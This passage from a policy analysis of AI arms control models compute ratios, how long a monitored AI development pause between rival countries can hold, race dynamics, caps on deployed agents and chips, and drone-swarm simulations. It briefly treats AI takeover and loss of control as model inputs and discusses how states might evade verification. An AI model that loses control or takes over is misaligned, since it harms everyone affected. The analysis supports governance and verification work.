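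In the third step, models of AI progress replace combat models. They estimate the speed of research from the amount of compute, as the AI Futures Project did for the secret project it modeled, but no country has yet experienced the events they describe. Combat models could at least be tested against the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, though they often failed to fit them.

There is also no agreed standard for a stable result. Plan A accepts an outcome in which a secret project would need more than a decade to succeed, while Scher and colleagues want no dangerous system at all. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect proof that a developer stayed below a limit would not show that the limit made anyone safer.

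The fifth step requires a stability threshold r, which here is the highest compute ratio at which the side with more compute still could not gain a decisive advantage. There is no agreed value for r. In Plan A's scenario, as Forethought describes it, the United States has ten times as much compute as China before the deal and 1.75 times as much in 2040. Even the later balance would be unsafe for China if r were 1.5, while neither country would need to cut anything if r were 20.

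Algorithms also affect this ratio, much as the skill of troops affects a ratio of tanks. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a secret lead of less than five months would let a country do as much with its chips as a rival with 50% more chips. Two countries with equal stocks would then already be at a threshold ratio of 1.5, and inspectors would not detect this even if they counted every chip correctly.

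The allowance for hidden forces is the easiest step to carry over to AI. For example, if r is 1.5 and either side could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents (h), then by the earlier formula, h/(r − 1), matched stocks would have to be at least 200,000 each. The next table gives the result for other hidden stocks, including Epoch AI's median and highest estimates of smuggling.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Lowest safe stock for each side if r is 1.5 | If r is 1.2 |
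|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 660,000 | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| 1.6 million | 3.2 million | 8 million |

These figures apply only if the danger depends on the ratio of the two countries' chips and both countries could use their declared chips to compete. Under a ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose, neither country could use its declared chips for the forbidden training, so declaring more would give no protection. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be just as dangerous whether each side had declared 20,000 or 20 million.

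## A calculated AI pause and how long it could hold

Proposals to limit compute lack an agreed stability threshold. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan instead measures safety in months. Gan models two countries that agree to stop improving their most capable AI, and asks how long each would have to respond if the other secretly resumed. The method is a form of calibration that aims for a pause neither side would gain by breaking. With Gan's chosen numbers, such a pause can hold for at most about 19 months, even if nobody cheats.

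### From a lead to a response window

In the model, one country leads and the other follows. The leader's AI can already automate the engineering work of building AI, and the model tracks progress from there to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The leader's speed depends on how much compute it puts into research and how much its own AI helps. Returns diminish, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year. At full speed, the leader covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three.

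The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by adopting the leader's algorithms. Each month this learning closes about 11% of the gap in capability, and at first it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. Let G be the gap, a the follower's own progress each month, and d the share of the remaining gap that learning closes each month. If a and d stay constant, the catch-up time is

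ln(1 + d × G/a)/d.

Suppose the gap is 30 points, and each month the follower gains 1 point from its own research and 13% of the remaining gap from learning. It starts by gaining 4.9 points a month, and that rate would close the gap in about six months. But the rate falls towards 1 point a month as the gap closes, so catching up takes about 12 months. Gan's full model, in which compute grows, also gives 12 months, because Gan chose the inputs to match an existing estimate. That estimate, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is of how long China would take to catch up if the United States halted.

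A leader that paused alone would therefore have about a year before the follower overtook it. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same but both keep adding compute, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two years. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. A rule that inspectors must detect a breakout within ten months would be adequate at first but too slow a year later.

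### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan then adds a game in which each country can keep the pause or secretly advance. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country.

| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

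These values come from a calculation in which survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries expect to share control equally unless one breaks out. Developing subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. Without monitoring, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by advancing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a joint pause to a race.

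If monitoring exposes a breakout within the response window, the rival restarts and both countries end up in the race, which is worth 1.0. A cheater therefore stands to gain 0.7 if it succeeds and lose 1.5 if it is caught. By the rule from the earlier inspection game, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%, to deter it. Let w be the window in months and m the rate at which monitoring would produce findings while a violation continued. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−m × w), so deterrence requires

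m ≥ 0.383/w.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Monitoring at that level can deter cheating, and so make cooperation possible, only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
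|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it expects from racing. Before then, an agreement is possible but not certain, because each country would race if it expected the other to.

The model sets a low standard for safety. Gan only requires that a country expect to do worse by cheating than by complying, whereas Davis and colleagues wanted NATO's defence to succeed in most plausible wars. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. If both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring at the start, they would have only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. To cut a cheater's chance of success to 10%, each would have to spend about 5.2, more than three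 times what the agreement is worth to it.

### What moves the date

The next table changes one input at a time in a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
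| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the required window to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 available at the start. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until the planned end of the pause is too close for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts as planned.

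Matched safety research extends the agreement by making the pause less risky and therefore more valuable. A larger share of control for the leader shortens the agreement, because the follower then gains less from cooperating and has more reason to break out. Raising the leader's assumed share from 50% to 60% shortens the agreement by 16 months. That share is a guess because, unlike the growth of compute, nobody can measure how two governments would share control after a race.

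### Equal compute and frozen compute

In RAND's European simulations, an attack by an equal force usually failed as long as both sides had enough divisions to cover the front. In this model, parity makes a pause harder to sustain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, so no agreement is possible unless monitoring becomes cheaper. The results differ because NATO's divisions could fight an invader, while a paused leader's chips don't slow a follower.

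The more compute the follower has, the longer the leader's lead must be for an agreement to be possible at the start: 11.6 months if the follower has equal compute, 7.3 months if it has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. These figures again assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

How the two sides reach compute parity also matters, because the equation for the follower's catch-up time does not include the leader's compute. If the leader cut its compute to the follower's level, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, but if the follower built up to the leader's level, it would need far less time. For a follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about 11 months at Plan A's starting compute ratio of ten to one, and less than six months at its final ratio of 1.75 to one.

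If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so the window as defined so far is zero. Gan therefore has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation is possible until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but never possible if six months' worth is enough.

The window shrinks during a pause only because compute grows, so a cap that stopped the growth would keep the window constant. Gan does not work out this case, but the paper's equations and baseline numbers imply a catch-up time of about 15 months at every date if the cheater also stays under the cap, or 12 months if it resumes building as soon as it cheats. Both are well above 6.89 months, so with the other inputs unchanged the agreement would not run out of time.

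Cooperation could also last longer if compute grew more slowly. Plan A includes a five-year pause, and its range for compute growth is 25% to 100% a year. Under the same equations, cooperation could last all five years at 25% growth, but only about 42 months at 100%. This supports Forethought's argument for capping hardware first. The AI Futures Project itself acknowledges the danger of letting unused compute build up.

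Better algorithms would weaken this cap, as they would any limit on compute. Compute grows fourfold a year in the baseline, not much faster than the threefold gain from algorithms. If researchers kept publishing better methods during the pause and a cheater could use them, the window would shrink nearly as fast as it does without a cap.

The model may also give the cheater too much compute. Gan's follower secretly runs its whole normal programme, whereas Plan A expects only about 1.5% of chips to stay hidden. If the follower could use only that share of its compute in secret, its catch-up time at the start of the pause would be about two years under the model's equations. However, a smaller project would be harder to detect, and the model treats projects of all sizes as equally hard to find.

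### A limit set from a breakout time

A September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI breakout time*, proposes setting the warning time first and deriving the limits from it. Its precedent is the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Negotiators would choose the permitted AI models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need an estimated two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The margin allows for error. If a team estimated to need three years needs only one, governments still have time to react, but a team estimated to need one year might need only four months.

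The essay treats capability and compute as partly interchangeable. A pause that allowed OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given limit on chips might leave the same breakout time as one that allowed an older model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, with twice as many chips. If somebody leaked a more efficient algorithm, the authority overseeing the pause could order the destruction of the most capable permitted model. The essay bases its numbers on judgement because it has no model of how fast a team would progress.

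Gan's equations suggest roughly what such a target might require, although they measure the time to reach the leader's level rather than a dangerous level. With compute frozen, the baseline follower would have to give up about 90% of its compute before its catch-up time reached two years. The cut is this large because the follower gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and its research speed falls only with the square root of compute. The other option is to cut off learning from the leader. In the full model, halving the rate of learning adds nearly three months to the initial catch-up time, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds a month and a half. Plan A's proposal to publish all AI research would presumably speed up learning and shorten the window.

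### The assumptions behind the date

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which estimates an American lead of four to eight months. It gives 18 months for full-speed development and a 75% chance of an AI takeover only as an example. The strong role of learning is also an inference. If catching up takes 12 months, a simplified version of the model implies that learning supplies 94% of the follower's progress when the lead is four months and 58% when it is eight.

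A more basic assumption is that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass it, but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The leader still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6, even if it waits out the full 36 months. If success means reaching that level first, the breakout fails. Month 18.9 matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

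The leader might also cheat. Gan assumes the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If that window shrinks as compute grows, and a secret advance equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends in month 12.4.

The result also changes when Gan replaces the game's risks with those from the simulated scenario, where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause carries 2.3%. In the payoff formula, such a race is worth −0.2 to each country, less than waiting while the other side advances. The leader would therefore not restart after discovering a breakout, and the follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. Lowering the risk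 of full-speed development from 75% to 25% makes the threat credible from the start, but a pause is then worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

The estimated benefit of a pause depends on what happens after one country reaches the final level. The baseline assumes that the first country to get there ends the danger from the other's AI, without specifying how, and a two-year joint pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If the other country's programme instead continues to the end and remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe with the same pause is 79%.

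Finally, monitoring in the model uses resources, but it never reveals secrets or raises false alarms. Coe and Vaynman's work on older treaties suggests that the risk of revealing secrets can be a larger obstacle than the resources needed.

### Other models of AI races

Gan's paper is too recent to have drawn much published criticism, but other researchers dispute the prisoner's dilemma at its centre. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the other to do the same. They argue that racing raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of AI. A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, also rejects the label. The two views may differ by little. Under Gan's numbers, if a lone breakout carried a 34% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%,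 it would be worth no more than a joint pause, and neither country would want to cheat on a rival that was complying.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give a simple condition for when one game turns into the other. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development of AI that can do most human cognitive work. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than one-half. Acceleration by either imposes a cost c on both. Accelerating against a careful rival pays only if

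(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the advantage of accelerating is 1.6. When c is 1, both countries accelerate. When c is 2, careful development by both is stable, but a race is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers the cost anyway. In that case, verification can help by letting each country show that it is being careful.

In a repeated version of the game, the two countries earn smaller returns from AI each round until one of them succeeds. Cooperation is easier when success is unlikely in any given round, provided that careful development brings higher returns in the meantime. Gan's game covers one review date at a time, so it leaves out the value of future rounds. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, analyzes a series of games and also finds that cumulative risks of catastrophe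 could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the two countries differ in ability. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and ask how bad a loss of control must be, relative to the benefit of winning, for pausing to serve each country's own interest. They find that countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal, which seems to agree with Gan's result on parity.

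Their formulas also give a reason to favour parity. Suppose the winner takes everything and the stronger side usually wins. Between equals, a joint pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country has an 88% chance of winning, the weaker country will keep to the pause only if losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad, because pausing leaves it with little hope of success. A large lead therefore gives the follower more reason to cheat, whereas in Gan's model it gives the leader more warning. Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, so their result does not depend on warning time.

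The most pessimistic of these models, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), considers two countries that are already racing and must decide when to deploy a powerful but possibly unsafe system. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever deployed first, so the damage cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Suppose deployment costs 10, has a 50% chance of being safe, and gives the whole prize to whoever goes first. Each country will then rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than 20. If a catastrophe would do 100 in damage to each country, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 120. For any prize between 20 and 120, both countries rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss. A worse catastrophe widens that range without slowing either country down.

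The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the first country waits. In the RAND model and in Gan's, both countries can hold back, so the danger of catastrophe gives them a reason to agree to do so. Tan accepts that reliable verification could calm the early part of a race by showing each country that its rival is far from ready. Near the end, verification could have the opposite effect, because a country that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan proposes pairing verification with a promise to share the benefits of AI, because in the model a country certain of half the prize has no reason to rush.

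## Limits on AI systems in use

A pause in development stops countries from improving their most capable AI, but they can still run the AI they already have on as many chips as they can buy. Some dangers grow with that use. For example, a government could set millions of copies of a permitted model to finding flaws in a rival's computer networks. A limit could therefore apply to deployed capacity. Negotiators might count the computing power that runs models, the number of AI agents at work, or the number of autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself.)

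### Chips that can train or run models

The same chips can train a model or run a finished one, and their owner can switch between the two by loading different software. Suppose a treaty lets a country keep 600,000 H100-equivalents on condition that they only run finished models. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, those chips could complete a training run at the lowest limit in the proposals described earlier, 10^24 FLOP, in about 70 minutes, and one at the highest limit, 10^27 FLOP, in 48 days.

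Spreading the chips over many sites might slow such a switch, because training needs fast connections between chips. But Harack and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, think a cautious planner should assume developers will learn to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency.

Training a model and running it also overlap. Developers improve models by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the better attempts, so much of this training consists of running the model. An inspector who knew only that a data centre was running a model could not tell whether the output was being sent to customers or used for training.

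A separate cap on running models, like a cap on training, therefore requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that about five years of serious effort could make verification possible. One scheme they describe would combine monitoring hardware in data centres with a jointly inspected site for confidential checks.

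### How many agents a chip can run

Even if inspectors could tell the two uses apart, a ceiling on chips would not set a fixed limit on the number of agents. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

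The estimate uses an index of how many requests a chip can handle at once when each agent works with a very long text. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("AI Chips' Total Capacity Grew 4.6-Fold in a Year"), explains that the result depends on a chip's speed, memory and connections to other chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do well on all three. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of the capacity to run agents but only half of the raw computing power.

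Each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). Suppose a treaty had frozen computing power in mid-2025 at a level that could run 1 million agents, but let owners replace old chips with new ones. With the mix of chips in use a year later, they could have run about 1.8 million agents within that limit. Freezing the number of chips or their electricity supply would have been less effective, as the table shows. The H200 is an older Nvidia chip, and the GB300 is a Blackwell chip.

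| What the treaty freezes | What owners do | Agents they can then run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Move to the mid-2026 mix of chips | 1.8 million |
| Number of chips | Replace every H200 with a GB300 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 8 million |
| Electricity supply | The same (Nvidia's figures) | 24 million |
| Number of chips | The same (Nvidia's figures) | 41 million |

The last two rows use results from a test of AI agents writing software, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. A GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 an H200 ran. Epoch AI estimates a factor of 8 for the same two chips. One likely reason for the difference is that the test, as NVIDIA describes it, counts only agents that respond at a required speed, which an older chip may barely manage. Negotiators would have to agree on a test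 before they could convert numbers of chips into numbers of agents. Epoch AI's index is also inexact. When the group checked it against a real model, the GB300 handled only about half the predicted work.

To keep the number of agents constant, the parties would have had to cut the ceiling on computing power by about 43% that year. They could not write the same cut into the treaty for every later year, because the gains are uneven. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chip to run 2.2 times as many agents as the GB300, a much smaller gain than the last one.

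Better software can also raise the number of AI systems in use without any new chips, and an inspector counting chips would miss the increase. According to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026), Nvidia's software improvements made one of its chips up to five times as productive in four months for work that needs quick responses.

These gains would not affect the balance much if both sides had them equally. But if only one country could buy the newest chips, it could run 1.8 times as many agents as a rival with the same computing power. That difference alone would be unsafe if the stability threshold, r, were 1.5.

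### Counting the agents themselves

A ceiling on agents would avoid this conversion, but the parties would need to agree on what counts as one agent. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model. It estimates that the AI hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough agents, using the most capable models, to work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, so this is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents.

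With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. A ceiling of 500 million agents would then not affect a country that used the best models, but it would force a country that used models like V4 Pro to cut back sharply, even though the first country might have the more dangerous force. Negotiators could set a separate ceiling for each class of model, but they would have to revise the classes often. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best ones.

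A ceiling on sessions would also encourage owners to get more work out of each one. A session that runs twice as fast does twice the work but still counts as one. The parties could instead count the total text that agents read and write. That would remove the advantage of speed, but inspectors would need detailed records of what each data centre had done.

### Simulated drone swarms

Drones are physical objects, so they look more like the tanks and missiles covered by older treaties. Two simulation studies are relevant to how many drones a defence needs. Neither derives an arms limit, but one can calculate the stability threshold r from each study's results.

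Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated a swarm attacking a valuable target, such as a ship, while a second swarm tried to intercept it. All the drones were armed. They found that the defence succeeds when the number of defenders is about

2 × A × N × (f)^0.6.

N is the number of attackers, and f is the attackers' rate of fire divided by the defenders'. A depends on the range of the weapons. It is 0.83 when the ranges are equal and 0.34 when the defenders' weapons reach 50% farther. The table applies the formula to an attack by 50 drones.

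| Defenders' advantage | Defenders needed | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 0.6 |
| They fire twice as fast | 55 | 0.9 |
| Their weapons reach 20% farther | 58 | 0.9 |
| Their weapons reach 50% farther | 34 | 1.5 |

In the simulation, the defence needs far more drones than the attack when their weapons are equal. The attackers steer around the defenders, who end up chasing them, and the defence fails if even one attacker gets through. With r below 1, no equal ceiling is safe. Negotiators could try to allow fewer attack drones than defence drones, but in this simulation the two swarms can have identical drones and differ only in how they fly.

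In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) asked how many defenders could protect a target from 50 attackers if a computer planned the defenders' routes. They gave a 10% advantage in weapon range first to the attackers and then to the defenders, and compared three ways of handling losses. The figures in brackets are the implied values of r.

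| How the model treats a drone that has probably been shot down | Attackers have longer range | Defenders have longer range |
|---|---|---|
| Its effect on other drones fades gradually | 52 (1.0) | 37 (1.4) |
| Its effect stops once its chance of survival falls to 50% | 65 (0.8) | 30 (1.7) |
| It goes on scaring attackers away | 21 (2.4) | 21 (2.4) |

The last row contains a mistake that Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". The planner puts drones where the enemy will destroy them, because in the model the wrecks still repel attackers. When the team tested its plans in 200 random runs that removed destroyed drones, the first two models' predictions were close to the results, but the third's were not. A treaty based on the third model would let an attacker have 2.4 times as many drones as the defender, although the highest safe ratio among the better results is 1.7.

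In the two better models, the limit is also sensitive to range. Shifting a 10% range advantage from one side to the other moves r from 1.0 to 1.4 in one model and from 0.8 to 1.7 in the other. If the defender has 100 drones, the attacker's limit could be anywhere from 77 to 167.

Software can matter as much as weapons. In another of Clark and colleagues' simulations, defenders chased scattering drones that could not fight back. An existing control program used all 10 defenders, while an improved plan needed only five.

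Both teams warn against treating their numbers as predictions for real drones. Walton and colleagues say their defender counts are not force requirements for any real battle, and Clark and colleagues do not claim to have found a universal law. The studies share two authors and use similar equations, so their agreement on how much small differences matter is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

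### What inspectors could learn about a weapon

A treaty might restrict what weapons may do rather than how many there are, for example by requiring a person to approve every attack. Harack and colleagues found that verifying detailed rules of this kind for mobile AI devices in weapons faces severe political obstacles. They judge that such rules can be verified only to a very limited extent today, and still only to a limited extent after five years of serious effort, although they expect rules on data centres to become verifiable in that time. To prove that its weapons obeyed the rules, an army would have to show a rival how they worked, which could help the rival defeat them.

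Limits on autonomy are technically hard to verify because software can change a weapon's autonomy without visibly changing the weapon. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks on its own can have the same body, camera and chip. An army could replace a drone's program hours after an inspector examined it. Permanently sealing the software would also prevent an army at war from making the updates it needs as the enemy changes tactics.

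Negotiators could avoid the question by counting every armed drone above a certain size as autonomous. New START had a similarly crude rule that counted each bomber as one warhead. A size rule would work well for large drones that need runways and hangars, but badly for small ones, because factories make them in large numbers for civilian buyers and a soldier can arm one in the field.

### Active and stored weapons

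Older treaties counted deployed and stored weapons separately. The CFE Treaty allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, of which only 16,500 could be in active units. The rest had to be in designated storage sites. New START limited launchers in a similar way. These rules let a country keep some weapons in reserve while limiting how many were ready for war.

Suppose both alliances were at the CFE limits and one secretly brought all its stored tanks into service. It would have 20,000 active tanks against 16,500, a ratio of 1.21. That is roughly the lowest estimate of r for Central Europe, so the reserve posed only a modest risk. The risk was smaller still because an army would need time to arrange crews, fuel and transport for 3,500 tanks, and a rival watching the storage sites would have a good chance of noticing.

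Idle chips in a working data centre can be switched on without such a delay. If each side were limited to using half its chips, a violator could double its active computing power within hours. The rival could switch on its own idle chips just as quickly, but only after it had noticed the violation and decided to respond. If that took a month, the violator would have twice as many agents in the meantime. If it used the extra chips for training instead, it could keep the improved model after the rival caught up.

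Storage would work better if owners removed the chips and sealed them in a warehouse far from any data centre. To use them again, a government would have to break the seals, move the chips and install them somewhere with enough power and cooling. This would probably take weeks, and inspectors could watch the warehouse. The arrangement depends on data centres having little spare space, which the parties would also have to check.

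Storage is a weaker safeguard for small drones, because an army can keep thousands in shipping containers and move them without attracting attention. Autonomy also removes one of the slowest steps in bringing a weapon into use, which is training an operator for each drone. If the drones are already in service under human control, a software update could make the whole fleet autonomous overnight.

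### The case for limits on use

A ceiling can still hold back a lot of growth even if it loosens over time. The capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year without a limit. If computing power had been frozen, that capacity would have grown by a factor of about 1.8, so the ceiling would have prevented nearly four-fifths of the increase. The parties could also meet every year to lower the ceiling, although a country that had just bought better chips would have a reason to resist.

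Hidden data centres are also a smaller problem for a limit on use than for a ban on training. By Nvidia's figures, a 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could run around 614,000 agents on GB300s. If r is 1.5 and the danger depends on the number of agents, each side would need a ceiling of at least 1.2 million agents to be safe against such a site. The hardware in Li and Bye's estimate could run more than a thousand times as many agents of the same model. A limit could therefore be far below what that hardware allows and still keep each side safe against several hidden sites, whereas under a low training limit, one hidden site could be enough to train a forbidden model.

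Some rules on use don't require counting agents. For example, Baker and colleagues describe a rule that would let a developer release a powerful model widely only after tests show that the risks are manageable. They point out that much of the inspectors' work is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors have to identify which models, data and code a data centre used. A system built to verify limits on training could therefore also check many rules on use. However, it would cover only large-scale computing, and a model that is dangerous in a few hundred copies could run on far fewer chips.

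The strongest resistance to a numerical limit may come from its economic cost. A cap on use takes away services that people already rely on, whereas a cap on training delays future products. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware in their estimate could bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, even if only a fifth of it served paying customers. They caution that demand may not grow that fast. If it does not, many chips will sit idle anyway, and a ceiling near actual use would cost much less.
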